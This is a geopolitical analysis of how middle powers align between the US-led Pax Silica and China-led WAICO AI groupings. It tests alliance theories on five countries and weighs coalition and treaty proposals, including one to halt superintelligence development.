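Pax Silica, the American-led group, began with seven signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF, a Washington think tank, reports in its timeline *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) that the group's declaration on supply chains had 25 signatories by August 2026, and that 35 countries had signed a looser AI Opportunity Statement. By November the declaration had 27 signatories, including the European Union. Published counts differ by one or two, partly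 because some include only countries.

The declaration isn't binding. Stanciuc writes in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (2026) that members get access to shared AI investment opportunities, and that the framework encourages joint projects and coordinated export controls. The AI Opportunity Statement concerns domestic policy, and its signatories commit to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

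Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads the initiative, has been open about its commercial purpose. He said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that "we must ensure American-led systems are the global default".

So far the United States has offered little money. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs a single 100-megawatt American data centre more than twice the full $250 million. The department also proposed up to $50 million for a system to verify cargoes with AI, starting in Panama. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (IANS, 2026)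 describes other offers, including Pax Pass, a platform to ease the movement of valuable AI products, and a training programme with Stanford University.

Hosting a project can raise harder questions than signing the declaration. The Philippines, a member since April 2026, plans a 4,000-acre industrial hub north of Manila. Joshua Bingcang, head of the Philippine agency responsible for the site, said in May that Washington had asked for the hub to operate under American law and for its American staff to have diplomatic immunity. Manila refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said he wanted legal certainty for investors.

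On 15 November, the seven founders signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, with Qatar, the UAE and India, which had joined early in 2026. They proposed working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security. Kazakhstan and the EU did not sign, but this is probably weak evidence of their standing, since the occasion was a retreat for founders and both had joined months later.

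### What Beijing offers and asks

Twenty-nine countries founded WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). The number had risen to 38 by mid-August (Stanciuc, *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026). China ratified the founding agreement in November, when its foreign ministry still gave the number of founding members as 38. A ministry spokesman said that China was taking the lead in ratifying (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026), which suggests that most other members had yet to do so.

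WAICO deals with AI governance and training more than supply chains. It has a decision-making council and a secretariat, and any state can join, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). At its launch, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If China divided the places equally among the other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year.

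China asks for little in return. In a position paper for a UN meeting in July, it argued that states should respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own path in technology. This may appeal to governments that dislike American conditions. China also says it opposes forcing countries to take sides.

A government doesn't need to join WAICO to use Chinese AI, because anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model. For now, this limits what Beijing can reserve for members, but The Times of Central Asia reports that Beijing is considering restrictions on foreign access to some of China's leading models. If it exempted WAICO members from those restrictions, joining would become much more valuable.

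The two groups also give their founders different benefits. Pax Silica includes Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which make products in the chip supply chain that are hard to replace. WAICO gives China diplomatic support from many countries but little technology that it lacks. Apart from China, only three WAICO members (Malaysia, Brazil and Russia) rank in the top 30 of a global index of AI capacity, according to The Asset.

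### The letter that may never have gone out

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June and WAICO three weeks later. On 14 August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, warning them that they could not combine Pax Silica with initiatives whose expectations conflicted with it. The department wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing," but did not name China.

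Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether officials would change it first. The State Department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". The letter had reportedly not gone out when IntelliNews published *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* a few days later, and it remains unclear whether Washington ever sent it.

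The report did not lead to an obvious retreat from WAICO. On 18 August the head of Kazakhstan's academy of sciences agreed in Beijing to expand cooperation with China on AI. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan were pushing back by late August, according to IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026).

Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, was also invited to join WAICO. In September its digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that the government would consider the invitation alongside its wider relations with China and other AI initiatives. Miguel Alberto Gomez, a researcher at Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, said joining would give Singapore access to technology it can't develop itself and make it less dependent on the United States and its partners. Other analysts warned that Washington might respond with technology sanctions.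 Despite its public interest in WAICO, Singapore was still able to join Washington's closest partners in signing the San Francisco Declaration two months later.

The draft letter would introduce the kind of exclusivity rule that gives the leader its advantage in Kikuchi and Liu's model, but the rule would work only if governments believed Washington would enforce it. The United States would lose some access to a large supplier of minerals if it expelled Kazakhstan, but if it did nothing, other members would learn that they could safely join both groups.

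The leak may still have deterred some governments. WAICO gained nine members in the month before it and no reported members in the three months after. However, China's November figure of 38 covers founding members and may leave out any that joined later.

### Five cases where the theories disagree

Each theory can explain some countries joining either group, so counting members can't show which theory fits best. The next table covers five cases where the theories' predictions differ at least partly. The United States counts as the stronger AI power in the table because of its lead in chips.

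| | Balance of power | Balance of threat | Bandwagoning for profit | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Keep Chinese suppliers to offset American power | Side with the United States against Iran | Join whoever offers the best chips | Keep both suppliers, even at a cost |
| Kazakhstan | Lean towards China | Seek American help against nearby Russia and China | Accept both offers; drop the worse one if forced | Join both; pay to stay in both |
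| South Korea | Help China stay competitive in chips | Side with the United States against North Korea and China | Protect its chip business in China | Sign with Washington but protect ties with China |
| Malaysia | Favour Chinese technology | Keep some distance from China over maritime claims | Follow the larger offer | Use both and keep a fallback |
| EU | Build its own AI, or work with China | Side with the United States against Russia, unless it fears Washington more | Join for chips and business | Join while keeping useful Chinese ties |

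Some of these predictions coincide. Balance of threat and bandwagoning for profit, for example, both predict that the UAE would align with Washington. The timing of a government's choice and evidence of what it gave up can help to distinguish between such explanations.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE made its most important choice before Pax Silica existed. The country's leading AI company, G42, is chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is the national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 used Huawei equipment and owned stakes in Chinese technology companies.

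In 2023 Washington extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to much of the Middle East. That December, G42's chief executive said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. It soon gave up its Chinese investments as well. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and in November 2025 the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips to the company. The UAE joined Pax Silica two months later.

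Bandwagoning for profit fits this sequence best, because the UAE gave up a working Chinese alternative to get American chips. Balance of threat predicts the right partner but not the timing, since the UAE had feared Iran for decades but G42 changed course within months of the new licence rule. Balance of power fits poorly, because the UAE strengthened the leading power at its rival's expense.

Schweller's examples of bandwagoning for profit mostly involve states that see an opportunity. The UAE also faced a penalty, because Washington could withhold the chips until G42 complied. Nearly two years passed between G42's promise to drop Chinese hardware and the approval of chip sales to the company itself. By then, G42 had made most of the concession, so it would have had little left to trade if Washington had refused.

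The UAE didn't side with Washington on everything. It joined BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia, in 2024. In 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, an AI model built on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Washington had made exclusivity a condition of supplying chips, where it had the most leverage, but the UAE kept mixing suppliers where it could.

### Kazakhstan

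Kazakhstan borders both Russia and China, and since independence it has tried to avoid relying on any one power, an approach it calls "multi-vector" diplomacy. Its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). In September, Kazakhstan was still the only country known to belong to both groups.

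Hedging predicts this behaviour most directly. Balance of threat can explain why a country between Russia and China would want American support, but not why it would then join a Chinese organisation that also includes Russia. Kazakhstan may have joined to reassure its neighbours after signing with Washington, but reassuring one power while seeking support from its rival is close to what Kuik means by hedging.

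A government that only wanted gains would also have joined both groups, as long as membership required almost nothing of it. The two explanations differ over what Kazakhstan would do if staying in both meant giving something up. Suppose Washington offered faster licences for Nvidia chips to Pax Silica members that left WAICO. A state that only wanted gains would leave if the faster licences were worth more to it than WAICO membership, whereas a hedger would accept slower deliveries to preserve a second relationship.

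Kazakhstan's resistance to the draft letter is slight evidence of hedging, since objecting to an unsent letter carries little risk. The country also relies on the two powers less evenly for technology than in its diplomacy. Its national supercomputer, launched in 2025, runs on Nvidia chips, and WAICO membership would not provide substitutes if Washington cut off further supplies. A dispute over access to models would harm it less, because it could run a Chinese model on the same machine.

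Kazakhstan's minerals may give it more freedom than most small AI customers have. Stanciuc notes that China has used its control over minerals to retaliate in the tariff war. Washington needs other suppliers, so punishing Kazakhstan for its ties to China could damage the supply chains that Pax Silica is supposed to protect.

### South Korea

Washington included Japan and South Korea at the launch of Pax Silica because of their role in advanced chipmaking, Fortune (2025) reported. South Korea signed Pax Silica at once and also signed the San Francisco Declaration. It had not joined WAICO by September.

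Balance-of-threat theory predicts South Korea's choice well. South Korea relies on American troops for defense against North Korea, whose only treaty allies are China and Russia. China also gave South Korea reason to be wary when it restricted tourism in 2017. Bandwagoning for profit predicts the choice less well, because South Korea's chipmakers sell heavily to China and stood to lose from coordinated export controls.

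South Korea did not have to give up its business in China when it joined Pax Silica. Samsung and SK Hynix still run large factories there. In 2025 Washington cancelled their waivers for American equipment, then gave both companies approvals for 2026 that they would need to renew. President Lee Jae-myung made a state visit to Beijing in January 2026, a few weeks after his government joined.

South Korea sided with the United States in diplomacy while protecting its economic relationship with China. Kuik would probably call this hedging, while Lim and Cooper would not, because South Korea's alliance leaves little doubt about where it stands on security. Balance-of-threat theory explains which group it joined, but hedging better describes how it treats its factories.

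South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, but this gives it less bargaining power than one might expect. Withholding the memory could hurt American AI companies, but it would also hurt South Korea's own exporters and endanger its alliance with the United States. Its position is more useful for resisting an American demand that would ruin its companies than for refusing to join an American group. The yearly approvals also show that Washington would rather keep the factories running under supervision than force them to close.

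### Malaysia

Malaysia and Indonesia were founding members of WAICO. Malaysia hosts large data centres for American companies and for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Much of their computing power comes from Nvidia chips.

Two decisions in 2025 suggest how Malaysia's government handles American pressure. In May a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips in a national project, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. In July, after American officials had complained about smuggling to China, Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips. It has been more open to Chinese suppliers where Washington has less leverage. One of its two 5G networks uses Ericsson equipment, but the operator of the other chose Huawei and ZTE.

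Hedging best describes this record, although much of the evidence is also consistent with states seeking profit. Malaysia gave way to the United States on chips, where it had no good alternative, but kept its diplomatic and commercial ties with China. Balance-of-power theory would predict a stronger preference for Chinese technology, and balance-of-threat theory would predict more distance from China, whose claims in the South China Sea overlap with Malaysia's.

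The arrangement would count as insurance only if it also protected Malaysian services in a cut-off. Foreign companies built many of the data centres for customers in other countries, so a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia may not have capacity for a Malaysian hospital. It may also contain American chips. Even with two sets of investors, the government would have no usable fallback without a plan for moving essential services.

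Public opinion elsewhere in Southeast Asia only partly supports balance-of-threat theory. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines joined the group led by the power that most of their respondents preferred in the ISEAS survey, but Singapore and Cambodia joined the other power's group. Singapore's large AI industry depends on American chips and companies, and this dependence probably mattered more than Singaporean respondents' general preference.

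### The European Union

The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU in June 2026, although France had reportedly opposed the idea. Critics feared that joining would weaken Europe's control over its own technology rules and export policy, and some in the Netherlands worried about new restrictions on ASML's sales to China. Germany, Italy and several other EU members had signed separately by November, but France had not.

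The EU had reasons to fear both AI powers. China supported Russia's economy during the war in Ukraine, and its rare-earth restrictions stopped some European car-part production in 2025. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, then withdrew the threat. The American suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was still in force when the EU signed.

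Balance of threat best explains the EU's choice of partner if we assume Russia was its greatest fear. European governments needed American weapons and intelligence, and China was Russia's most important partner. But a defender of the theory could have explained a refusal just as easily by citing Greenland and the suspension. The EU's case therefore supports the theory less strongly than South Korea's, where the main dangers were all reasons to choose a single partner.

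Some evidence also supports bandwagoning for profit. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says that the initiative would create opportunities for European business. In an August 2025 joint statement with Washington, the EU had said that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. That sum is far larger than the Pax Silica Fund, but the purchases would benefit American sellers as well as Europe, and the plan did not depend on Pax Silica membership.

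The EU's tender for large AI computing centres is modest internal balancing, although the centres will probably need American chips. By Chan's definition, the EU isn't hedging, because it isn't using China to offset the United States. Joining the leader's group while paying for more computing capacity at home is closer to buying time.

### Did WAICO's members side with the weaker power?

None of the five cases supports Waltz's prediction very well. WAICO might seem to, because its members joined a group led by the power with fewer chips, and it has more members than Pax Silica.

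Other explanations fit many of these states better. Russia and Cuba are under American sanctions, so balance-of-threat theory predicts their choice too. Brazil had its own grievance over the American tariffs of 2025. Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO, while its main enemy, India, belongs to Pax Silica. For a poor country with no quarrel with either power, free training and a seat on the council may have been reason enough to join.

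Membership also does little to limit American power. WAICO's published aims centre on governance and training, and it has no equivalent of the coordinated export controls that Pax Silica encourages. Members can keep buying American chips. To balance in Waltz's sense, a state would have to strengthen China against the United States, for example by choosing Huawei chips when it could afford Nvidia's.

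### How much weight a signature can bear

Signing either agreement commits a government to little. Bean writes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and question why it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. The AI Opportunity Statement is even looser, because the State Department describes it as agreement on a "common purpose" and "shared vision". A government that signed it has committed to much less than G42 did when it gave up Chinese hardware.

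Membership also depends on who was invited. India was absent when Pax Silica began in December 2025 but joined in February 2026, so it would have been wrong to read its initial absence as a refusal. WAICO is open to any state, so staying out of it is slightly better evidence of reluctance, but a state with a small foreign ministry may have had other priorities.

Governments choose which groups to join, but companies buy much of the AI stack. A bank in Kazakhstan will probably keep its American cloud provider until price, law or a shortage gives it a reason to change. The UAE is unusual because people at the top of the state also control its main AI company. Elsewhere, most purchases could stay the same after a government joins a group, and a country could move towards one supplier without its government signing anything.

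The record is also short. Pax Silica is a year old and WAICO is less than five months old, whereas a data centre can take years to build and pay off. Governments agreed to some of the contracts they are now carrying out before either group existed. Anyone comparing the theories in December 2026 also already knows what the five governments did, which makes it easier to choose a version of each theory that fits.

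Licensing data would provide a stronger test. Researchers could compare how quickly Washington approves chip exports to new Pax Silica members and to similar countries that stay out, before and after the members sign. If approvals speed up only for members, joining brings a material reward, and later decisions to sign would be better evidence of bandwagoning for profit. If approval times don't change, many signatures may be little more than diplomatic courtesy.

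## Could weaker states balance together?

Governments have mostly dealt with the AI powers on their own, which leaves each government with little to bargain with. Together they would have much more. The EU, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Canada have a combined economy slightly larger than America's, and they make several things that neither AI power can easily replace, such as lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory.

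Weaker states could balance together over AI by building shared capability, such as computing centres and models. They could also pool purchases and rules, so that a supplier has to satisfy many governments at once, or act together to stop either the United States or China from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The last is far more ambitious, because members would have to punish one of these powers as well as depend less on them.

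### The cost of acting separately

The best argument for cooperation is that countries can fragment the world economy and leave themselves worse off when they try to escape a hegemon's influence separately, as Clayton and colleagues showed in 2024.

In their leading example, each country can use a hegemon's service, a domestic one or both. The hegemon's service improves as more countries use it, while a domestic service improves only as more of that country's firms use it. Governments first set subsidies and restrictions, then the hegemon makes its demands, and finally firms produce.

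The hegemon's demands leave a country no better off than its fallback would, so the government tries to make the fallback as good as possible. In the simplest version of the model, it bans the hegemon's service and subsidises a domestic alternative. Each country that leaves makes the hegemon's service less useful to those that remain, which gives them more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

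Suppose, for illustration, that the hegemon's AI is worth 100 to each country when everyone uses it. A country that relies on it neglects its own AI, which is then worth only 40, so the hegemon can demand up to 60 and leave the country with 40. If the country shuts out the hegemon's AI and builds up its own, it gets 60. Every government makes the same calculation and ends up with 60, although each would have had 100 if the hegemon did not coerce them and they did not protect themselves.

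This does not mean that countries should submit, since submitting would leave them with only 40 in the example. Complete separation is also an extreme result. In a later version of the paper, Clayton and colleagues note that countries in their general model might even be worse off without a hegemon, because a hegemon does some good by bringing everyone onto one system.

The home-made services in the model each serve a single country. If several countries shared one, it would benefit from scale too, and might be worth 80 to each of them instead of 60. Clayton and colleagues do not model this case, but the gain from scale is the economic reason for building together.

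### Modular sovereignty

In September 2026, Brookings set out the most detailed plan for weaker states to balance together. Under this approach, which it calls "modular sovereignty", states keep control and choice at the most important layers of the AI stack and accept dependence at others. Members would share what requires scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing. Each would control its own applications, and none would have to contribute at every layer.

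Brookings suggests starting with Europe, Japan and South Korea, and with AI for factories, robots and infrastructure. American platforms are less established in these uses than in offices, and a new general-purpose model would have to compete with Chinese models that cost almost nothing to obtain. Forethought likewise advises middle powers to build factories and robots rather than their own frontier AI, because catching up with the United States seems very hard.

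Industrial AI is a difficult market for the coalition because China is already strong in it. China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024 and had about 4.5 times as many robots in operation as Japan. Brookings therefore wants the coalition to concentrate on hospitals, power grids, ports and other critical systems, where a buyer may reject a Chinese controller whatever its price. That market is much smaller, since an ordinary factory will often take the cheaper robot.

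Japan's Noetra project could be the starting point for a coalition. Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in it, and it is developing models for robotics, with one planned for around fiscal year 2028 and another for around 2030. But its computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still restrict its access to hardware. Sharing models and data would make the coalition's members less dependent on foreign developers, but not much less dependent on American chips.

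Brookings compares two earlier European projects, Airbus and Gaia-X. Airbus succeeded as a company with its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and customers who placed binding orders. Gaia-X, an attempt to create a European data and cloud infrastructure, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. East Asia Forum's *Putting the AI into Asia* describes a proposal for an Airbus-style consortium of Asian middle powers, which would need a common data policy and skilled staff as well as pooled computing power.

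Airbus is a good example of how to organise a joint project, but it would be optimistic to expect an AI project to have as long to catch up. Airbus was founded in 1970 and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. It could arrive late and still compete because an airliner design can sell for decades, whereas an AI model can be out of date within a year.

### The spending gap

The sums available are small compared with what the leading firms spend. The table shows each amount as a share of the $700 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle may spend on capital projects in 2026, with euros converted at about $1.17.

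| Item | Amount | Compared with the five firms' 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|
| EU "gigafactories" (large AI computing centres), public and hoped-for private money | €30 billion, over several years | 5%, or about 18 days |
| Public part of that programme | Up to €10 billion | Under 2%, or about 6 days |
| All purchases by EU public authorities | About €2 trillion a year | More than three times as much |

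The comparison overstates the gap in one way, because the American companies are building for customers worldwide and a coalition focused on industrial AI would not have to match them. It understates the gap in other ways. Two-thirds of the €30 billion is private investment that the programme is meant to attract, some of the money will go to Nvidia, and the first centres will probably not open until about mid-2028.

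A fairer test is whether the coalition could pay for its own more modest plan. Brookings estimates that a credible effort in industrial AI would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. Common EU borrowing could fill part of the gap. However, every member state must agree to the EU's long-term budget, opponents would probably challenge the borrowing in court, and repayments on the EU's pandemic debt begin in 2028.

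### Buying and regulating together

Public purchasing is the only figure in the table on the same scale as the American companies' spending. Brookings proposes that governments commit a fixed share of their purchases in areas such as telecommunications, defence and robotics to suppliers from member countries. A company with a firm contract can borrow against it, and early customers would provide the operating data that industrial AI needs. Japanese and Korean firms could bid in Europe, and European firms in Japan and South Korea.

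If EU authorities committed 1% of their purchases to the coalition's products, they would spend €20 billion a year on them, twice the public money for the gigafactories. Most of this would replace spending that governments had already planned. But if the products cost 20% more than foreign ones, buyers such as hospitals or railways would pay about €3.3 billion of that €20 billion for independence, and would have to pay it from their own budgets.

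World Trade Organization rules also limit how far governments can favour particular countries' suppliers, although they make exceptions for security. The EU's SAFE defence programme is a partial precedent. According to RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, Canada was the first country outside the EU to join, which lets Canadian firms bid for European defence contracts.

Setting common rules costs weaker states less than making joint purchases, and European rules, backed by the size of the European market, have already changed how large American technology firms behave. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht doubts that this will continue. He argues that such rules worked best when few politicians were paying attention, and that an AI developer that finds a European rule burdensome can now ask the US government for help. A group of countries might resist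 US pressure better than the EU alone, but only if they all cared equally about the rule.

### Small coalitions

A coalition could also do without a central fund or a large membership. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, written for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, Liu (2026) argues that complete self-reliance in AI is impossible and that trying to achieve it can backfire. Liu recommends small groups of states that trust each other and are strong in different parts of the supply chain. The goal is "balanced interdependence", in which every member needs the others and none can dominate.

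Liu's example is the supply chain for chips that use light to move data. The French company Soitec specialises in the base material, Israel's Tower Semiconductor in wafers, and Sweden's Sivers and America's Lumentum in lasers. Companies built this network for commercial reasons, which shows that such cooperation can work without a treaty or a large budget.

But when each state supplies one essential part, any of them can also halt production for the rest. If a chain has four essential suppliers and each has an independent 95% chance of delivering throughout a given year, all four will deliver in only about 81% of years. A great power that wanted to break the chain could pressure the weakest government. Lumentum's role also gives Washington direct leverage over the chain. Balanced interdependence may discourage members from coercing one another, but it protects them from outsiders only if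 they have more than one source for each part.

The approach is popular with governments, perhaps because it requires little of them at first. In his Davos speech, quoted by Hague (2026), Mark Carney called for coalitions formed issue by issue. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026), Canada has given up on comprehensive AI legislation in favour of building its own capacity, narrower laws and issue-based coalitions. In October, Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the EU to outline a Middle Power Charter on defending their independence and cooperating on essential technologies. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, called for the charter to put technological sovereignty and global AI governance at its centre. Without a budget or a product, though, such a charter would be more like Gaia-X than Airbus.

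### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

None of these plans would stop an AI power from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. In their AI Scenarios paper, Amadori and co-authors concluded that a middle power acting alone could neither compete in the race nor halt it, which left the Vassal's Wager as a last resort. They have since proposed a treaty under which middle powers would work together to prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

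Members would accept inspections to verify that they were not doing dangerous AI research themselves. They would then put pressure on everyone else in stages:

1. They restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
2. If a country outside the inspection system pursues dangerous research, they tighten the export controls and impose targeted sanctions.
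3. If it continues, they move to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation.
4. In an extreme case, they treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack, which would allow members to claim a right of self-defence.

The treaty would set out in advance which research triggers which penalty, and all members would act at the same time. Outsiders would know which limits not to cross, and a superpower that retaliated would have to spread its retaliation across the whole group. The treaty would take effect only once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, so the first to sign would not face a superpower alone.

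Amadori and co-authors expect each new member to make staying outside a greater disadvantage. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, and the race would end. Kikuchi and Liu found the same kind of cascade in their model of clubs, except that here the weaker states start it.

The threshold measures a coalition's size, not its ability to hurt an AI power. The EU and India together would roughly meet it, but apart from ASML they control few of the hardest steps in making AI chips. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control many of those steps, yet they have well under a tenth of the world's output and about 3% of its people. An effective coalition would need both groups. But Taiwan and South Korea would then have to threaten an embargo against the country that helps defend them, and Leicht thinks using this kind of leverage would be economically suicidal.

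Penalties may also be weakest when members need them most. A government that believed it was two years from superintelligence might accept almost any economic loss to get there. Amadori and co-authors recognise this and answer it with the provision on self-defence. But both AI powers have nuclear weapons, so a threat to attack their data centres would be hard to believe. The treaty would have its best chance early, while the powers still doubted that superintelligence was near, but middle powers would then doubt it too and have less reason to sign.

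MIRI, an American research institute that also wants to halt superintelligence, has proposed an agreement that relies on the United States and China as leading members. MIRI notes that monitoring non-members is most burdensome at the start, when there are many of them and few members to share the work, and that small countries are the most likely to hesitate for this reason. Under its plan, the major economies carry much of this early burden. A treaty that began without either superpower would leave the work to states with smaller intelligence services, which would have to monitor the two most secretive and best-defended programmes in the world.

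### Why members would hold back or leave

All of these plans give each state a reason to let others pay. Suppose ten states can each contribute 10 to a joint project, and each contribution is worth 2 to each of the ten. If all contribute, each gains 20 and pays 10, for a net gain of 10. A state that refuses while the other nine pay gains 18 and pays nothing. If every state refuses for this reason, they all gain nothing.

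Brookings proposes to solve this by giving access only to those who contribute, so a state that refused would get 0 instead of 18. That should work for a computing centre, which can turn away users. It works less well for political benefits, because if a coalition's existence made Washington more careful about suspending AI models, countries outside it would benefit too. It does not work at all for the treaty, since a state that had contributed nothing would be just as safe from superintelligence as one that had risked an embargo.

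An AI power can also pay members to leave the coalition. In the example, the power would have to offer the first state slightly more than 10. The remaining nine would then gain only 8 each, so the next state would leave for slightly more than 8, and the three after it for slightly more than 6, 4 and 2. After five departures, the project would be worth nothing to the other five. The power would have spent just over 30 to destroy a coalition worth 100 to its members.

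A hegemon might be able to offer members even less if they expected others to leave, because nobody wants to be the last to accept. Clayton and colleagues describe the same weakness in their 2024 paper. When a hegemon offers a country good terms for giving up its protective policies, the country considers its own gain but not how its decision increases the hegemon's power over everyone else. The hegemon may also offer most to the countries whose protective policies would do most to encourage others, which are the members a coalition most needs to keep.

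Chatham House lists guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs among the rewards for committing fully to one superpower. Washington could also threaten a state with tariffs or less military cooperation. Its draft letter on exclusive membership was broad enough to cover a coalition that had nothing to do with China.

A coalition could make leaving more expensive. If each member in the example lost a deposit of 10 when it left, the same five departures would cost the power just over 80. Brookings wants long-term purchasing commitments to discourage leaving, though it would let members keep their own partnerships with American and Chinese firms. But penalties for leaving also discourage governments from joining. This is one of Leicht's objections to the treaty, which he says offers "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection".

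Members also fear different powers. Japan worries mostly about China and depends on American protection, while Canada and several European countries have recently had to worry about the United States. If the United States offered Japan a stronger security guarantee for leaving a joint AI project, Japan might reasonably accept, and Canada could do little to match the offer. A treaty whose members had to make up a fifth of the world's population would be even more divided. Without India, it would have to recruit several very populous countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, some of which have good relations with China.

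Some potential partners have even coerced each other. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. Both are among the three partners Brookings would begin with. Their leaders now meet often, but a South Korean official might still hesitate to make an essential service depend on Japan.

Even if no state leaves the group, bargaining together has a drawback, because it could let the hegemon combine all its threats. Clayton and colleagues found this effect when a government bargains on behalf of its firms. If Europe, Japan and South Korea negotiated jointly over AI, the United States could use Japan's dependence on its military protection to get a European rule on cloud services changed.

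### Does a coalition that cannot win still help?

A coalition can improve its members' terms without matching the leader. The next table uses the earlier example, in which the hegemon's AI is worth 100 to each country.

| What the country does | Value of its fallback | Most the hegemon can demand | What the country keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the hegemon and neglects alternatives | 40 | 60 | 40 |
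| Shuts out the hegemon and builds its own AI | – | – | 60 |
| Uses the hegemon's AI and keeps a shared alternative | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The shared alternative is worse than the hegemon's AI, but it helps countries because they could switch to it, even though none needs to in the last row. If maintaining it cost each member 10, they would still end up with 70, more than they would get from separate national systems. If it cost each of them more than 20, they would do better to build their own.

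Clayton and colleagues' estimates for trade and finance also support a limited effort. They conclude that countries could gain much of the available security with little overall fragmentation by finding additional suppliers for a few key inputs that hegemons control. A believable plan may help even before it is carried out, since a hegemon has reason to offer better terms to countries that would otherwise protect themselves.

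The benefit depends on which layer the coalition covers. In the earlier example, a country would suffer 10 units of harm from losing American chips and 3 from losing American models. If a shared model reduced the second figure to 1, Washington's combined threat would fall only from 13 to 11. A coalition of Europe, Japan and South Korea could therefore bargain much better over models and cloud services but remain almost as exposed to a chip cut-off as before.

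Its members could try to offset this with their own hold over American companies, which need Dutch machines, Korean memory and Japanese materials. Brookings advises against threatening to withhold these, because that would invite the confrontation the coalition is trying to avoid. It hopes that better-organised mutual dependence would encourage restraint on all sides. Restraint is plausible when a demand matters little to Washington, but less so when American officials consider it essential to national security.

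Data on past coercion give only partial support to the idea that a stronger position deters it. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) examines 45 government decisions to start or answer economic coercion. Trading relationships that scored above 0.8 on its measure of lopsidedness made up 31% of all pairs of countries but 71% of the cases of coercion. The country that started the coercion had the advantage in 32 of 36 decisions. In the nine decisions to retaliate, the retaliating country had the advantage in only three, so some governments retaliate from a weaker position.

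This seems to suggest that a coalition could make coercion rarer by making its members' relationships with the AI powers less unequal. However, the United States and China have the advantage over nearly every other economy, so almost any target would be in a lopsided relationship with them. The study also found that neither concentrated on the partners over which it had the greatest advantage. A coalition may therefore reduce how much its members have to concede when an AI power threatens them, without making threats less frequent.

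## What would make hedging last?

A government hedging alone controls only some of the conditions that make hedging work. It can find a usable second supplier, keep its switching costs low and offer the powers something they need. The other three depend mostly on the powers, which must tolerate its ties to both, remain rivals and stay close enough to compete. Hedging can last while all six conditions roughly hold, and a government can watch each one for signs of trouble.

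### A second supplier that is good enough

The second supplier doesn't have to match the leader, only to do the customer's work.

For AI models, many customers already seem to have such an alternative. OpenRouter lets developers send requests to many companies' models. American models' share of its traffic has fallen from around 70% to closer to 30% in a year, according to *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026). Price is one likely reason. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5, about 36 times as much. However, OpenRouter's users have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are not typical customers, and American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market.

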